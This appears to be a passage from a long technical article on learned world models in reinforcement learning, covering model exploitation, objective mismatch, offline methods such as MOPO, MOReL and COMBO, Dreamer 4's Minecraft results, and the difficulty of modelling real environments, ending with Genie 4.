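| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers had almost perfect scores in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the actual game. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, because the model could not switch to the outcome in which a fireball forms. The high score there came more from the model leaving out the danger than from the policy finding a trick. At 1.00, the score in the model was about a third higher than in the game. At 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the controller did better in the game.

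Extra randomness has drawbacks. Too much makes the model too hard to learn in, and the average score fell again at a temperature of 1.30, although the results were more consistent. Designers also can't tell from scores inside the model which temperature is best, so they have to test the controllers in the actual environment. The temperature also applies to all the model's predictions, including those that were already accurate.

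It also can't restore a danger that the model's rules exclude. Ha and Schmidhuber ended an imagined run only when the model predicted a more than 50% chance of death in the next frame, because they found this more stable than sampling deaths at random. Under the same rule, a model of the edge path would never show a fall, even if it predicted the 5% risk exactly.

Exploitation isn't always severe. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested a planner that uses a latent model on swinging up a simulated two-link pendulum, and predicted returns stayed close to actual returns. The test covered three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the short horizon and replanning at every step prevented exploitation, but it reports the comparison only for this task and warns that models of other environments may be less accurate.

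### When better predictions give worse control

Training a more accurate model may not solve these two problems, because the training loss averages over all the recorded steps, while the quality of a plan may depend on a few of them. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem objective mismatch in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

A model with a larger prediction error can lead to a better decision. Suppose 2% of the two-path robot's recorded steps are on the edge. One model predicts the inner path perfectly but underestimates the risk of falling on each edge step as 0.1%. Another predicts the edge correctly but wrongly gives each inner step a 1% risk. The first model's average loss is about 0.003 higher than a perfect model's, and the second's is about 0.010 higher. With a penalty of 1 for falling, the edge path is worth 0.85 and the inner path 0.70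 under the first model, so the robot takes the edge. Under the second model, they are worth 0.53 and 0.58, so the robot takes the inner path, which is the better choice.

Lambert and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. They trained the models with PETS and compared each model's accuracy on recorded steps with the reward the planner earned using it. The planner tended to earn more with models that better predicted recordings of expert behaviour, but they found no clear relationship between reward and accuracy on data from the full range of states. In a separate test on the cart, the reward peaked and then declined during training while the prediction error was still slowly falling.

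They also searched for changes to the last layer of a cart model, which contains about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the planner's reward without making the predictions less accurate. The average reward fell from 176 to 98, although the model's accuracy on recorded data improved slightly. The planned actions were similar for most of the run, but a small difference at one moment changed the outcome. A good accuracy score therefore can't rule out a model that leads to bad plans, though this search doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

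One possible remedy is to give more weight to the steps that matter for the task. Lambert and colleagues weighted each step by its closeness to an expert's route, which helped the planner when data were scarce. The method requires knowing a good route in advance. Training only on data very close to the route made the planner worse, because the model could not predict what would happen after a small deviation.

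Models like MuZero's are trained directly on rewards and values, which reduces the mismatch, but they may discard events that matter for a later goal. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed solutions in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and concluded that the best way to learn a model was still an open question.

### Remedies while the agent still collects data

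An ensemble makes it harder for a policy to exploit one network's mistakes, because averaging the networks' predictions reduces the effect of each mistake. This protection fails when the networks share a mistake, as in the MBPO failures that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found even with one-step rollouts.

An agent can also stop a rollout when the model's predictions become uncertain, instead of using a fixed length. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* defines a trusted region of states and cuts each rollout before it leaves that region. It proves that, for rollouts that stay inside the region, a policy that improves by more than a certain threshold in the model also improves under the true dynamics. This threshold depends on the largest model error in the region and the maximum rollout length.

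A larger region allows longer rollouts and gives the agent more to practise on, but it may include worse predictions, which weakens the guarantee. The region must also match where the model is actually accurate. If all the networks confidently but wrongly predict that the edge is safe, the rollout continues along it.

Fresh data from the current policy can correct a model's confident mistake. As the policy changes, it reaches states that were rare in the old recordings, so a model that was accurate enough for the old policy may fail for the new one. Janner and colleagues derive two versions of their performance guarantee. One uses the model's error under the new policy, which they note is hard to control because the model is trained on data from the previous policy. The other uses the error under the previous policy and has to allow for how much the policy has changed.

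A fixed model would fail most often in states that only the updated policy visits, so some recent robot systems keep updating the model. World-VLA-Loop, described in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, trains robot policies inside a video model and adds each updated policy's rollouts to the model's training data. The Dreamer agent in *DayDreamer* also kept training its model on new experience while the robot learned to walk.

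For the two-path robot, this correction requires a real fall. If the robot first falls on its 25th edge step, the model's estimated risk rises from zero to 4%. With a penalty of 1, the edge path's estimated value drops to 0.588 and the robot switches to the inner path. Without the penalty, the estimated value is 0.728, so the robot stays on the edge and will probably fall again.

Fresh data also correct some mistakes more reliably than others. A robot that overestimates a risk may never correct its mistake, because of the deadlock that Schmidhuber described, whereas one that underestimates a risk finds out by getting hurt. An agent that trains only on recorded data can't correct even an underestimate, so it needs some form of pessimism about unfamiliar states.

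## Training from recordings alone

Offline training is the extreme case of data efficiency because it requires no new real steps. It is useful where mistakes do harm, since no half-trained policy acts in the real world. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a car's controller could learn from recordings of a safe driver instead of practising in traffic. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) mentions health care and industrial automation, where an expert has to oversee any exploratory action. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) also warns that a software agent learning in a live user account could misuse someone's money or take some other irreversible action.

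Some risk remains, because the finished policy still has to take its first real step.

### Why errors persist

No new data corrects the model as the policy drifts away from the recordings. If the two-path robot's recordings contain 20 edge steps and no falls, the estimated risk stays at zero however long training lasts, and the policy can practise thousands of imagined edge crossings without ever falling. Kidambi and colleagues cite an earlier proof that planning in such a model without safeguards can produce a policy arbitrarily far from the best one.

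In practice, models help even without safeguards. D4RL is a set of recordings from simulated robots, with policies scored so that 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. In tests by Yu and colleagues, MBPO averaged about 24 across 12 of these datasets, while SAC, the model-free method inside it, averaged about 4. But Kidambi and colleagues found that a model-based learner without safeguards could reach a good policy and then lose it. On three of their four simulated robots, performance could drop quickly after a few hundred policy updates. They saw the drop by running each policy in the simulator, which a team with only recordings could not do.

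The main remedy is pessimism, which means training the agent as if unfamiliar situations were worse than the model predicts.

### MOPO's penalty for uncertainty

MOPO, the method of Yu and colleagues, trains the policy much as MBPO does but subtracts a penalty from each imagined reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an upper bound on the model's error for that state and action, and λ converts this error into lost value. By reasoning similar to the simulation lemma, the gap between a policy's return in the model and its true return is a discounted sum of the errors along its imagined rollouts. If the penalty at each step is at least as large as the error, the return in the penalised model can't exceed the true return. Training therefore raises a lower bound on real performance.

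For the two-path robot without a penalty for falling, no value exceeds 1, so λ can be 1. Suppose the designers know that the model may misplace up to 5% of the probability on each edge step and none on the inner path. The penalty reduces the edge path's value from 0.857 to 0.672, slightly below its true value of 0.698. The inner path keeps its value of 0.698, so the robot takes it.

The guarantee compares the learned policy π̂ with every other policy π:

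true return of π̂ ≥ true return of π − 2λε(π)

The term ε(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's imagined rollouts. It should be small for the policy that made the recordings, so MOPO should do about as well as that policy or better. It can also match a much better policy if that policy stays where the model is accurate.

All of this requires a valid u, which nobody has for a neural network. MOPO instead uses the largest standard deviation that any member of the ensemble predicts, and the designers tune λ. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It can also fail: if the recordings contain no falls, a table fitted to them predicts no variation on the edge, so the penalty is zero where the robot most needs it.

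A more careful estimate would account for the number of recorded steps. After 20 steps without a fall, a standard 95% upper limit on the risk is about 14%. With that as the penalty, the edge path is worth only 0.34. The robot would need 69 recorded edge steps without a fall before it chose the edge, and if the true risk were 5%, a run that long would happen only 3% of the time. But if the edge were safe, a robot with fewer recorded steps would keep avoiding the better path.

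### MOReL's halt state

MOReL draws a hard boundary. It divides all pairs of state and action into known and unknown, and changes the model as follows:

- Known pair: the model predicts the next state and the reward as usual.
- Unknown pair: the imagined run moves to a state called HALT, where it stays and receives a reward of −κ at every step.

In theory, a pair is known if the model provably misplaces at most a share α of the probability there. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and call a pair unknown when any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold:

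maxᵢⱼ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖ > threshold

If rewards lie between −R and R and κ = R, they prove that a policy's value in the pessimistic model exceeds its true value by at most 2γRα/(1 − γ)², plus a term for errors in predicting the starting state. Model exploitation can therefore gain little. The price, beyond similar error terms, is at most:

2R/(1 − γ) × E[γᵀ]

T is the number of steps before the best policy first enters unknown territory. If it never does, this loss is zero. Suppose the recordings cover only the inner path and the discount factor is 0.9, at which the edge path is better. In MOReL, every imagined crossing by the edge path halts at the first edge step, so the robot takes the inner path and earns 0.478 instead of 0.594. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every offline method must lose nearly as much as MOReL. The loss comes from gaps in the recordings,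 which no algorithm can fill without further assumptions.

MOPO's policy may cross a short uncertain stretch if enough reward lies beyond it, which Yu and colleagues see as a possible advantage. MOReL's boundary seems safer where a single step can be fatal. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar boundary but gives zero reward after the halt, which deters a policy only if continuing would have earned more than zero.

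### COMBO's lowered values

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, doubted that neural networks could estimate their own errors well enough. On two tasks, they compared MOPO's uncertainty estimate with the model's true error and found that it predicted the error poorly. Their method leaves the imagined rewards alone and adjusts the value estimates:

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′) − β × [ρ(s, a) − d(s, a)] / d_f(s, a)

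Here ρ is how often the current policy visits the pair in the model, d is how often the pair occurs in the recordings, and d_f is its frequency in the mixture of recorded and imagined steps used for training. Suppose a pair makes up 10% of imagined steps and 2% of recorded ones, and the mixture contains equal parts of each. The pair's value falls by β × 0.08/0.06, or 1.33β. If the two frequencies were swapped, its value would rise by the same amount.

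For a large enough β, the estimated value of a policy, averaged over starting states, is no higher than its true value, though estimates for individual states can still be too high. A second result limits how much worse the learned policy can perform than the policy that made the recordings. This limit tightens with more data and a more accurate model, but it may require a large β.

All three methods penalise unfamiliarity rather than danger. If the recordings contain thousands of edge crossings, the model can predict the 5% risk of a fall accurately. In theory, MOPO then penalises the edge very little and MOReL not at all, and COMBO may even raise its value. The penalty MOPO uses in practice also grows with randomness in the environment, so it would still make the edge less attractive, but it would equally penalise harmless outcomes that are just as random. Pessimism about unfamiliar situations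 gives the robot no reason to avoid a familiar danger, so the designers still have to penalise falls.

### What pessimism gains and costs

The D4RL datasets differ in the policies that produced them. "Random" recordings come from an untrained policy and "medium" ones from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" contains what an agent recorded while learning, and "medium-expert" adds expert runs to weaker ones. The table averages the published scores over three simulated robots. CQL is a model-free method that lowers the values of unrecorded actions. COMBO extends this idea to imagined steps.

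| Method | Random | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5 | 24 | 21 | 51 |
| MBPO, no pessimism | 15 | 15 | 40 | 24 |
| MOPO | 20 | 29 | 53 | 44 |
| MOReL | 39 | 72 | 61 | 86 |
| COMBO | 21 | 78 | 67 | 101 |
| CQL, no model | 18 | 69 | 42 | 91 |

Pessimism improves the average score for every kind of recording, but it can lower the score in a particular case. On the medium-expert recordings of Hopper, the one-legged robot, imitation scored 112, MBPO 56 and MOPO 24. MBPO's runs varied widely, so exactly how much the penalty lowered the score is uncertain, but MOPO clearly failed to recover expert behaviour that was in its data. Yu and colleagues suggest that narrow recordings make it harder to learn a model that generalises.

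Models help most when the goal changes. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated two-legged runner learning to run, and the new reward was for jumping. The best recorded run would have earned 1,809 under that reward. CQL, which doesn't use a model, scored 741, while the model-based methods scored higher, with MOReL at 3,229, MOPO at 4,017 and COMBO at 5,309. In another test, the recordings came from a robot arm that had learned to open a door, and the new task was to close it. COMBO succeeded 98% of the time, against 66% for MOPO and 37% for CQL.

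No method fully made up for poor recordings. A simulated four-legged robot trained with MOReL scored 3,663 using data from a partly trained policy, but 1,001 using the same amount of data from a random policy.

Some offline results also depend on uncounted steps in the real environment. According to the COMBO paper, researchers had commonly chosen settings such as the size of the penalty by running policies there. On a physical robot, that would bring back the risk that offline training is meant to avoid. COMBO instead chooses its settings using only the recordings and the model, by checking that imagined actions don't receive inflated values.

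Newer scores make the ranking less certain. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists an average of 81 for CQL on the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert recordings of the same three robots. In the older scores, CQL averages 67 and COMBO averages 82. Imitation's average is also higher in the newer scores, at 65 compared with 32, so the recordings or the implementations probably differ. COMBO's lead over model-free methods may be smaller than the table shows.

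Zhang and colleagues' own method uses a language model that reads the environment's source code and writes a controller. It averaged 177 on three maze datasets, against 62 for CQL. On the nine locomotion datasets it averaged only 60, below imitation, which suggests that knowing the exact rules does not make precise physical control easy. Other researchers have moved offline training from simulated robots to real ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines PPO with a MOPO-style penalty based on epistemic uncertainty.

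### Dreamer 4's offline diamonds

Dreamer 4, published in September 2025, attempts a much longer task, mining a diamond in Minecraft. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 trains on the recordings described earlier, 2,541 hours of play by paid players, and on a log of events such as crafting a tool.

Training has the three phases described earlier: pretraining the world model, imitating the players, and reinforcement learning inside the frozen model. Two details of the middle phase help keep the model from predicting success too often. Hafner and colleagues draw half of the training clips from moments when a player completes one of the 20 tasks. The policy imitates only those clips, while the video model trains only on the other half because successes are overrepresented in the selected clips. They also prevent the task description from influencing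 the predicted video, so that the prediction depends on the agent's actions rather than its goal.

In the last phase, the policy's loss is:

loss = ½ mean⁻[log π] − ½ mean⁺[log π] + 0.3 × mean[KL(π ‖ π_imitation)]

The first mean covers actions that turned out worse than the value estimate, and the second covers the rest. Minimising the loss makes the first group less likely and the second more likely. The KL term penalises departures from the imitated policy. Suppose the imitator takes the edge path 1% of the time. A policy that takes it half the time has a divergence of 1.6, while one that never takes it has a divergence of 0.01. The penalty is therefore small for dropping a habit but large for adopting something the players rarely did.

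Dreamer 4 guards against model errors differently from MOPO and MOReL. It relies on the players' behaviour to keep the policy in situations that the model's training data covers well, rather than estimating where the model is wrong. That suits recordings of competent people, but it would make a new goal like the jumping task harder to reach.

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in the actual game for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, starting in random worlds with nothing in hand.

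| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned vision-language model | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Imitation from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4, with imagined practice | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 succeeded in over 90% of episodes at every step up to the stone pickaxe. Practice inside the model raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to make one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Because the agents with and without this practice started from the same pretrained model, this is good evidence that a policy can improve on its demonstrators' recordings without any new real steps. Pretraining on video contributed even more of the gain, raising the success rate of imitation from 0.6% to 16.9%.

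The diamond result is weaker evidence. A rate of 0.7% means seven episodes in 1,000, which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.3% and 1.4%. The agent also followed a fixed list of prompts during the test, from collecting logs to making each tool, so it didn't work out the route to a diamond alone. When trained and tested without task prompts, the agent that imitated from the world model made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of episodes.

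The result also does not show that offline training needs little data. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recordings. VPT, an earlier Minecraft agent from OpenAI, imitated about 100 times as many hours of video and never made even a wooden pickaxe in this test. But DreamerV3 had already found diamonds with about 1,400 hours of its own play, although it had simpler crafting controls and could read its inventory directly. Offline training replaced the agent's own trial and error with experience supplied by people.

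### A person inside the model

An agent's score is an indirect test of its world model, because a cautious policy may avoid situations the model predicts poorly. Hafner and colleagues therefore had a person play inside the model, using a mouse and keyboard to attempt 16 tasks such as building a wall, riding a boat and fighting a monster. The person completed 14, compared with five in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in a large structure the player hadn't built, probably because the recordings it was trained on often continued that way. An agent trained in a model with this fault would earn rewards for work it hadn't done.

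The model's developers chose the sixteen tasks, which are a small sample, and each task lasts much less than an hour. The model's memory is short at 9.6 seconds, though the earlier models in the test had 1.6 seconds or less. Items in the inventory sometimes blur or change. Hafner and colleagues call the model far from a full clone of the game.

The Minecraft test also can't show whether the method is safe, because it counts the items an agent collects, not how often its character dies. Hafner and colleagues trained the same kind of model on 180 hours of robot video. A person could steer the simulated arm to pick up objects and flip a bowl, but the researchers did not train a robot policy in the model. Amigo and colleagues have since trained policies for real robots in a similar video model.

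Neither Yang nor Hafner and colleagues treat purely offline training as the final goal. Yang objects that offline methods need pessimism, can be unstable, and depend heavily on their settings. He proposes training agents mostly in a world model, with occasional real steps to test the policy and correct the model. Hafner and colleagues also list small amounts of corrective real experience among their next steps. For the two-path robot, a few real steps along the edge, with someone ready to catch it, could reveal a risk that more imagined practice would not.

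## Why complex real environments are hard to model

Most of the world models described so far cover a game, a simulated robot or a few tasks on one real robot. A busy street or a kitchen is much harder to predict. More recordings and larger models should help with some difficulties, such as hidden state, contact between objects and rare events. They help much less when people adapt to the agent, when the environment changes, or when the recordings are misleading about what actions cause.

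### Hidden state and limited memory

An environment is partially observable if the agent's observations leave out something that affects what happens next. A model can often infer this hidden state from the past by keeping a belief b(s), the probability of each possible state s. After an action a and a new observation o, the belief becomes:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts where the action may have led, and P(o | s′) gives more weight to states that fit the new observation.

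Suppose the edge of the robot's platform is intact on half the days, with a 1% risk of falling per step, and cracked on the others, with a 9% risk. The camera can't detect the crack. If the robot has taken 20 edge steps today without falling, the probability of a crack has dropped from 50% to 16%, and the risk of the next step is 2.3%. A model that uses only the last 5 steps would estimate the risk at 4.2%, and one with no memory would estimate 5%.

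More data can teach a network which clues to remember, and more computation can lengthen its memory. But a long memory takes a lot of computation in a model that generates video, because any earlier frame may matter for the next one. PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025) quotes Google's explanation of this problem in Genie 3, a model that generates scenes a user can explore. When a user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to refer back to what it generated then, several times per second. At 24 frames per second, that minute contains 1,440 frames, while Dreamer 4 can draw on only 9.6 seconds.

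Memory also can't recover information that never affected an observation. If a crack changes nothing the robot can see or feel until the edge gives way, the robot needs another sensor to detect it beforehand.

### Contact and deformable objects

Contact between objects can multiply a model's small errors. Suppose a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres hits a second one head-on, and the second rolls one metre and hits a third, and so on. If the model places the first ball 0.1 millimetres too far to one side, it predicts that the second ball will arrive 1.7 millimetres off course, the third will arrive 28 millimetres off course, and the fourth will miss its target by about half a metre. Each collision multiplies the error by about 17, so making the model ten times as accurate lets it predict less than one extra collision.

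Single collisions are easier to model. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models on simulated collisions between two balls, and the predictions were almost perfect for sizes and speeds like those in the training data. Replanning after each contact also corrects errors before they grow, so contact is a bigger problem for long imagined rollouts than for step-by-step control.

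Soft objects are hard to describe. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a towel can fold anywhere, and its folds hide much of its surface. Liquids are similarly hard to describe. *WorldModelBench* (2025), a test of video generators, scores videos on five physical laws, chosen partly because current models often broke them, and gives one point for each law followed. Under these laws, for example, solid objects must not distort irregularly or pass through each other, and liquids must not flow unnaturally. The test catches obvious errors, but a video in which a towel slips from a robot's gripper a second too late could still get full marks, even though a policy trained on it would learn the wrong grip.

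### Rare events

If one of the robot's tyres bursts on average once in a million steps, a set of 100,000 recorded steps has about a 90% chance of containing no burst. To estimate the rate to within about 10%, the designers would need roughly 100 bursts, or 100 million steps.

Even if the recordings include a burst, training does little to make the model predict bursts well, because of objective mismatch. A model that predicts a one-in-ten-million risk of a burst has an average log loss only 0.0000014 higher than a model with the correct rate.

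Scale helps most when a rare event is a new combination of familiar things. In another test by Kang and colleagues, each video showed a red ball and four other objects falling and colliding. The four objects came from eight types, and the researchers held out ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. People judged 67% of the model's videos of the held-out combinations physically implausible when it had trained on 6 combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The number of training videos also rose, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the improvement could come from the added variety, the added videos or both.

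By the same reasoning, a model that has seen many dogs and many motorways might predict reasonably well what happens when a dog runs onto a motorway. A 10% rate of implausible videos is still high for training an agent to handle emergencies, and some rare events involve speeds or forces beyond any in the recordings. Developers of self-driving cars create such events in simulators.

### People who adapt and environments that change

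When other people or agents are present, the outcome of an action depends on what they do:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ μ(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

Here b is the other person's action, μ is the probability that they take it, and T gives the physical result of both actions together. A model trained on recordings learns the combined effect of T and μ, so its predictions can become wrong when μ changes, even if the physics stays the same.

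People change their behaviour when they learn what to expect. Suppose a model is trained on recordings of drivers who rarely stop for pedestrians, so pedestrians step out in front of only 1% of approaching cars. If a new self-driving car always stops, pedestrians may learn this and step out in front of it 20% of the time, but the model will still predict 1%. More recordings of the old drivers can't correct the model, because they don't show how pedestrians respond to a car that always stops. The designers would need fresh data from the new car, or evidence of how pedestrians adapted to similar changes elsewhere.

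The physical environment can change too. Suppose wear raises the risk of each edge step from 5% to 15%. A model that pools 1,000 old steps with 100 new ones would typically estimate 5.9%. With 10,000 old steps, it would estimate 5.1%, so more old data makes the prediction worse. Using only the 100 new steps removes this bias, but the estimate would typically be off by 3.6 percentage points.

Data from many environments can help a model handle change that follows a pattern. A model trained on data from hundreds of ageing platforms could detect early signs of wear and treat the platform's condition as hidden state. Its predictions would still be less reliable for a kind of damage that none of those platforms had.

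### When recordings mislead about causes

An action can be correlated with an outcome it didn't cause. This often happens because of a confounder, something that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. If the recorded data doesn't include the confounder, the model may attribute the confounder's effect to the action.

Suppose a person steered the two-path robot while it made its recordings, and could tell whether the platform was wet. The platform was wet on half the days. The person chose the edge on 90% of dry days but only 10% of wet ones. The first step along the edge has a 3% risk of a fall when dry and a 23% risk when wet, but the recordings don't show whether the platform was wet.

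- Risk in the recordings: 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%
- Risk if the robot takes the edge every day: 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 23% = 13%

The model learns the 5% figure. A million more recordings by the same person would only make that estimate more precise. Comparing the members of an ensemble would not reveal the problem either, because they all learn the same figure.

Confounding can make a helpful action look harmful. Drivers brake hard when a crash is likely, so if the data leaves out the hazards they were reacting to, a model may learn that hard braking leads to crashes. A planner that used this model would avoid braking in the situations where it is most necessary.

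If the designers realise that water matters, they can fix the robot's model by adding a moisture sensor. Or the robot can collect its own data. Because it can't detect water, water can't influence its choice of path, so its average results would reflect the 13% risk. But the robot would then have to take real steps at the edge on wet days, which offline training was supposed to avoid.

### Physical laws or familiar cases?

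A model that had learned the laws of motion could predict situations unlike its training data. To test whether video models do this, Kang and colleagues made videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball thrown sideways and falling. They trained models with 22 million to 310 million parameters on up to 3 million videos of each scenario. Given the first three frames of a new video, each model generated the rest, and the researchers compared the balls' speeds with the correct ones.

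For the ball at constant speed, the largest of these models had an error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the range of the training data. This was close to perfect, since a correct video measured the same way has an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce this error. A mid-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. An even larger model with 456 million parameters did no better.

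The mistakes suggest that the models were copying similar training examples. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a model could make a slow ball reverse partway through a video, although nothing had touched it. When all the balls in the training data were red and all the squares were blue, a model could turn a red square into a ball. Colour had the most influence on which examples the models copied, followed by size, speed and shape.

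These small models were trained only on simple shapes, and the researchers acknowledge that people also find it hard to derive exact laws from data. A model trained on much more varied video will encounter fewer situations unlike those in its training data. That makes it more useful, but it also makes it harder to tell from ordinary videos whether the model has learned a law or is relying on similar training examples.

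*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) compared generated videos with films of real physical experiments and found that models that made more realistic-looking videos were not necessarily better at physics. The models it tested are now old, and include the first version of OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Text prompts also make it hard to judge whether a model understands physics. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated video of a falling apple may reflect the physics of the scene, or just a prompt that asked for a falling apple.

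### Good directions from an incoherent map

A model can predict accurately and still be faulty, even when its environment is simple and fixed. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for New York City taxi rides. The transformers almost always predicted a legal next turn.

The researchers then tested whether these predictions fitted a single street map. Two routes that end at the same junction should allow the same next turns, and routes that end at different junctions should differ in the turns that can follow. The transformers often failed both tests. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the predictions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them running over other streets. Forced detours made some transformers much worse at finding a valid route. A transformer trained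 on random drives coped better with detours than those trained on efficient routes, probably because it had seen more unusual turns.

A robot's world model could have the same fault, predicting every step correctly on the usual routes but failing after one unexpected push.

### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent capable of reaching a wide range of goals must have a coherent model of its environment. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can reconstruct an approximate model of the environment from its choices, even if its designers trained it with a model-free method.

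The goals in the theorem are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or alternatives between such sequences. The agent must reach each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. For a transition with true probability P, the reconstructed probability P̂ then satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose the robot has to take 100 edge steps, and someone puts it back after each fall. It reaches its goal if it turns left first and then falls at most k times, or if it turns right first and then falls more than k times. With a 5% risk per step, the chance of at most 4 falls is 44% and the chance of at most 5 is 62%. Under the best policy, the robot therefore turns right when k is 4 and left when k is 5. An observer who checks the first turn for each k can infer that the robot falls about 5 times in 100 steps.

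The guarantee is weak for rare events. With sequences of 50 sub-goals and a δ of 4%, the reconstructed value of the 5% risk can be off by up to 4.5 percentage points, so it could be as low as 0.5%. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 point would take sequences of about 990 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent may not need to learn some unlikely transitions.

The theorem also assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent, and transition probabilities that never change. Every state must be reachable from every other, which excludes permanent damage, such as a fall that destroys the robot. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything and to agents that choose partly at random. For random choices in a fully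 visible environment, its bound is looser. With about 50 sub-goals and the same δ, the error in the 5% risk could be almost 12 percentage points.

The taxi experiment is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees nothing about goals with only one sub-goal, such as reaching a single destination. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only its next step while its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

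In a small test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, models were reconstructed from agents that failed completely at some goals. The models' average error still fell as the agents became able to handle longer sequences, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sequence length. So the strict requirement on every goal may not be necessary, at least in simple environments.

If the theorem carries over to more realistic settings, the obstacles in this section also limit model-free agents, because any generally capable agent has to learn how its environment works. But the model an agent needs to pursue new goals may not be enough when the environment changes. Transition probabilities often don't show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, and an agent may need to know this when part of the environment breaks or is replaced.

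### Genie 4

Genie 4, which Google DeepMind previewed on October 27, 2026, is a recent attempt at a world model for almost any scene. A user describes a place in words or supplies an image, then moves through the scene with the keyboard and changes it with more text. According to Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, the model generates 24 frames per second with matching sound.

In *Genie 4*, Google DeepMind describes the model as its most realistic and interactive world model yet, with colliding objects, flowing water and people who behave naturally. Deutscher (2026), in *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model*, reports that Google's video generator Gemini Omni helps make the scenes realistic and its reasoning model Gemini 3.8 Flash helps keep the frames consistent.

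The company also says that objects and visual details can drift, especially in long sessions, after several complex edits or as the user moves around. It says that modelling interactions between several independent agents remains a research problem, and that the model can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy and supports only a few minutes of continuous interaction. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* says scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit for Genie 3. In *Genie 4 is now available*, Google still recommends Genie 3 for longer runs, as it now lasts up to three minutes per generation.

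Some of the drift appears much sooner. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports errors that viewers noticed in the launch videos. A castle tower changed from square to round within about 11 seconds, and a motorcyclist acquired a helmet he hadn't been wearing. These informal observations cover only a few clips, so they don't show how often such errors occur. The article also notes that Google's launch examples came without a reproducible physics benchmark, so it remains unclear how Genie 4 would do on tests like those of Kang and colleagues.

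Google suggests using Genie 4 to train robots and other agents. In one Google DeepMind experiment, the language model Gemini 4 Argon wrote a plan for a robot and sent the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the scene was running. A caption such as "the gripper lifts the cup" describes a result, but a real robot sends commands to its motors and may drop the cup. A video that follows the caption can show the robot succeeding when its commands would have failed. As in Dreamer 4, the model's predictions should depend on the agent's own commands, including those that fail, rather than on a description of the task.

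## Building simulators of robots and roads from real data

Genie 4 aims to model almost any scene, but a developer who wants to train a robot or test a self-driving car needs only a simulator of one workbench or one city's streets, provided that policies that succeed in it also succeed in the real world. Engineers can write such a simulator by hand or train one on recordings. A learned simulator can include things that are hard to program, such as a crumpled towel or a hesitant cyclist, but objects in it can vanish, which a hand-written simulator prevents.

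### The gap between simulation and reality

Policies trained in a simulator often do worse in the real environment because of a mismatch between the two, which researchers call the simulation-to-reality gap. For robots, Yang traces the gap to differences in images and physics. Either difference can cause trouble on its own. A missing shadow can confuse a policy that relies on a camera, and a motor that responds slightly later than its simulated version can make a robot stumble.

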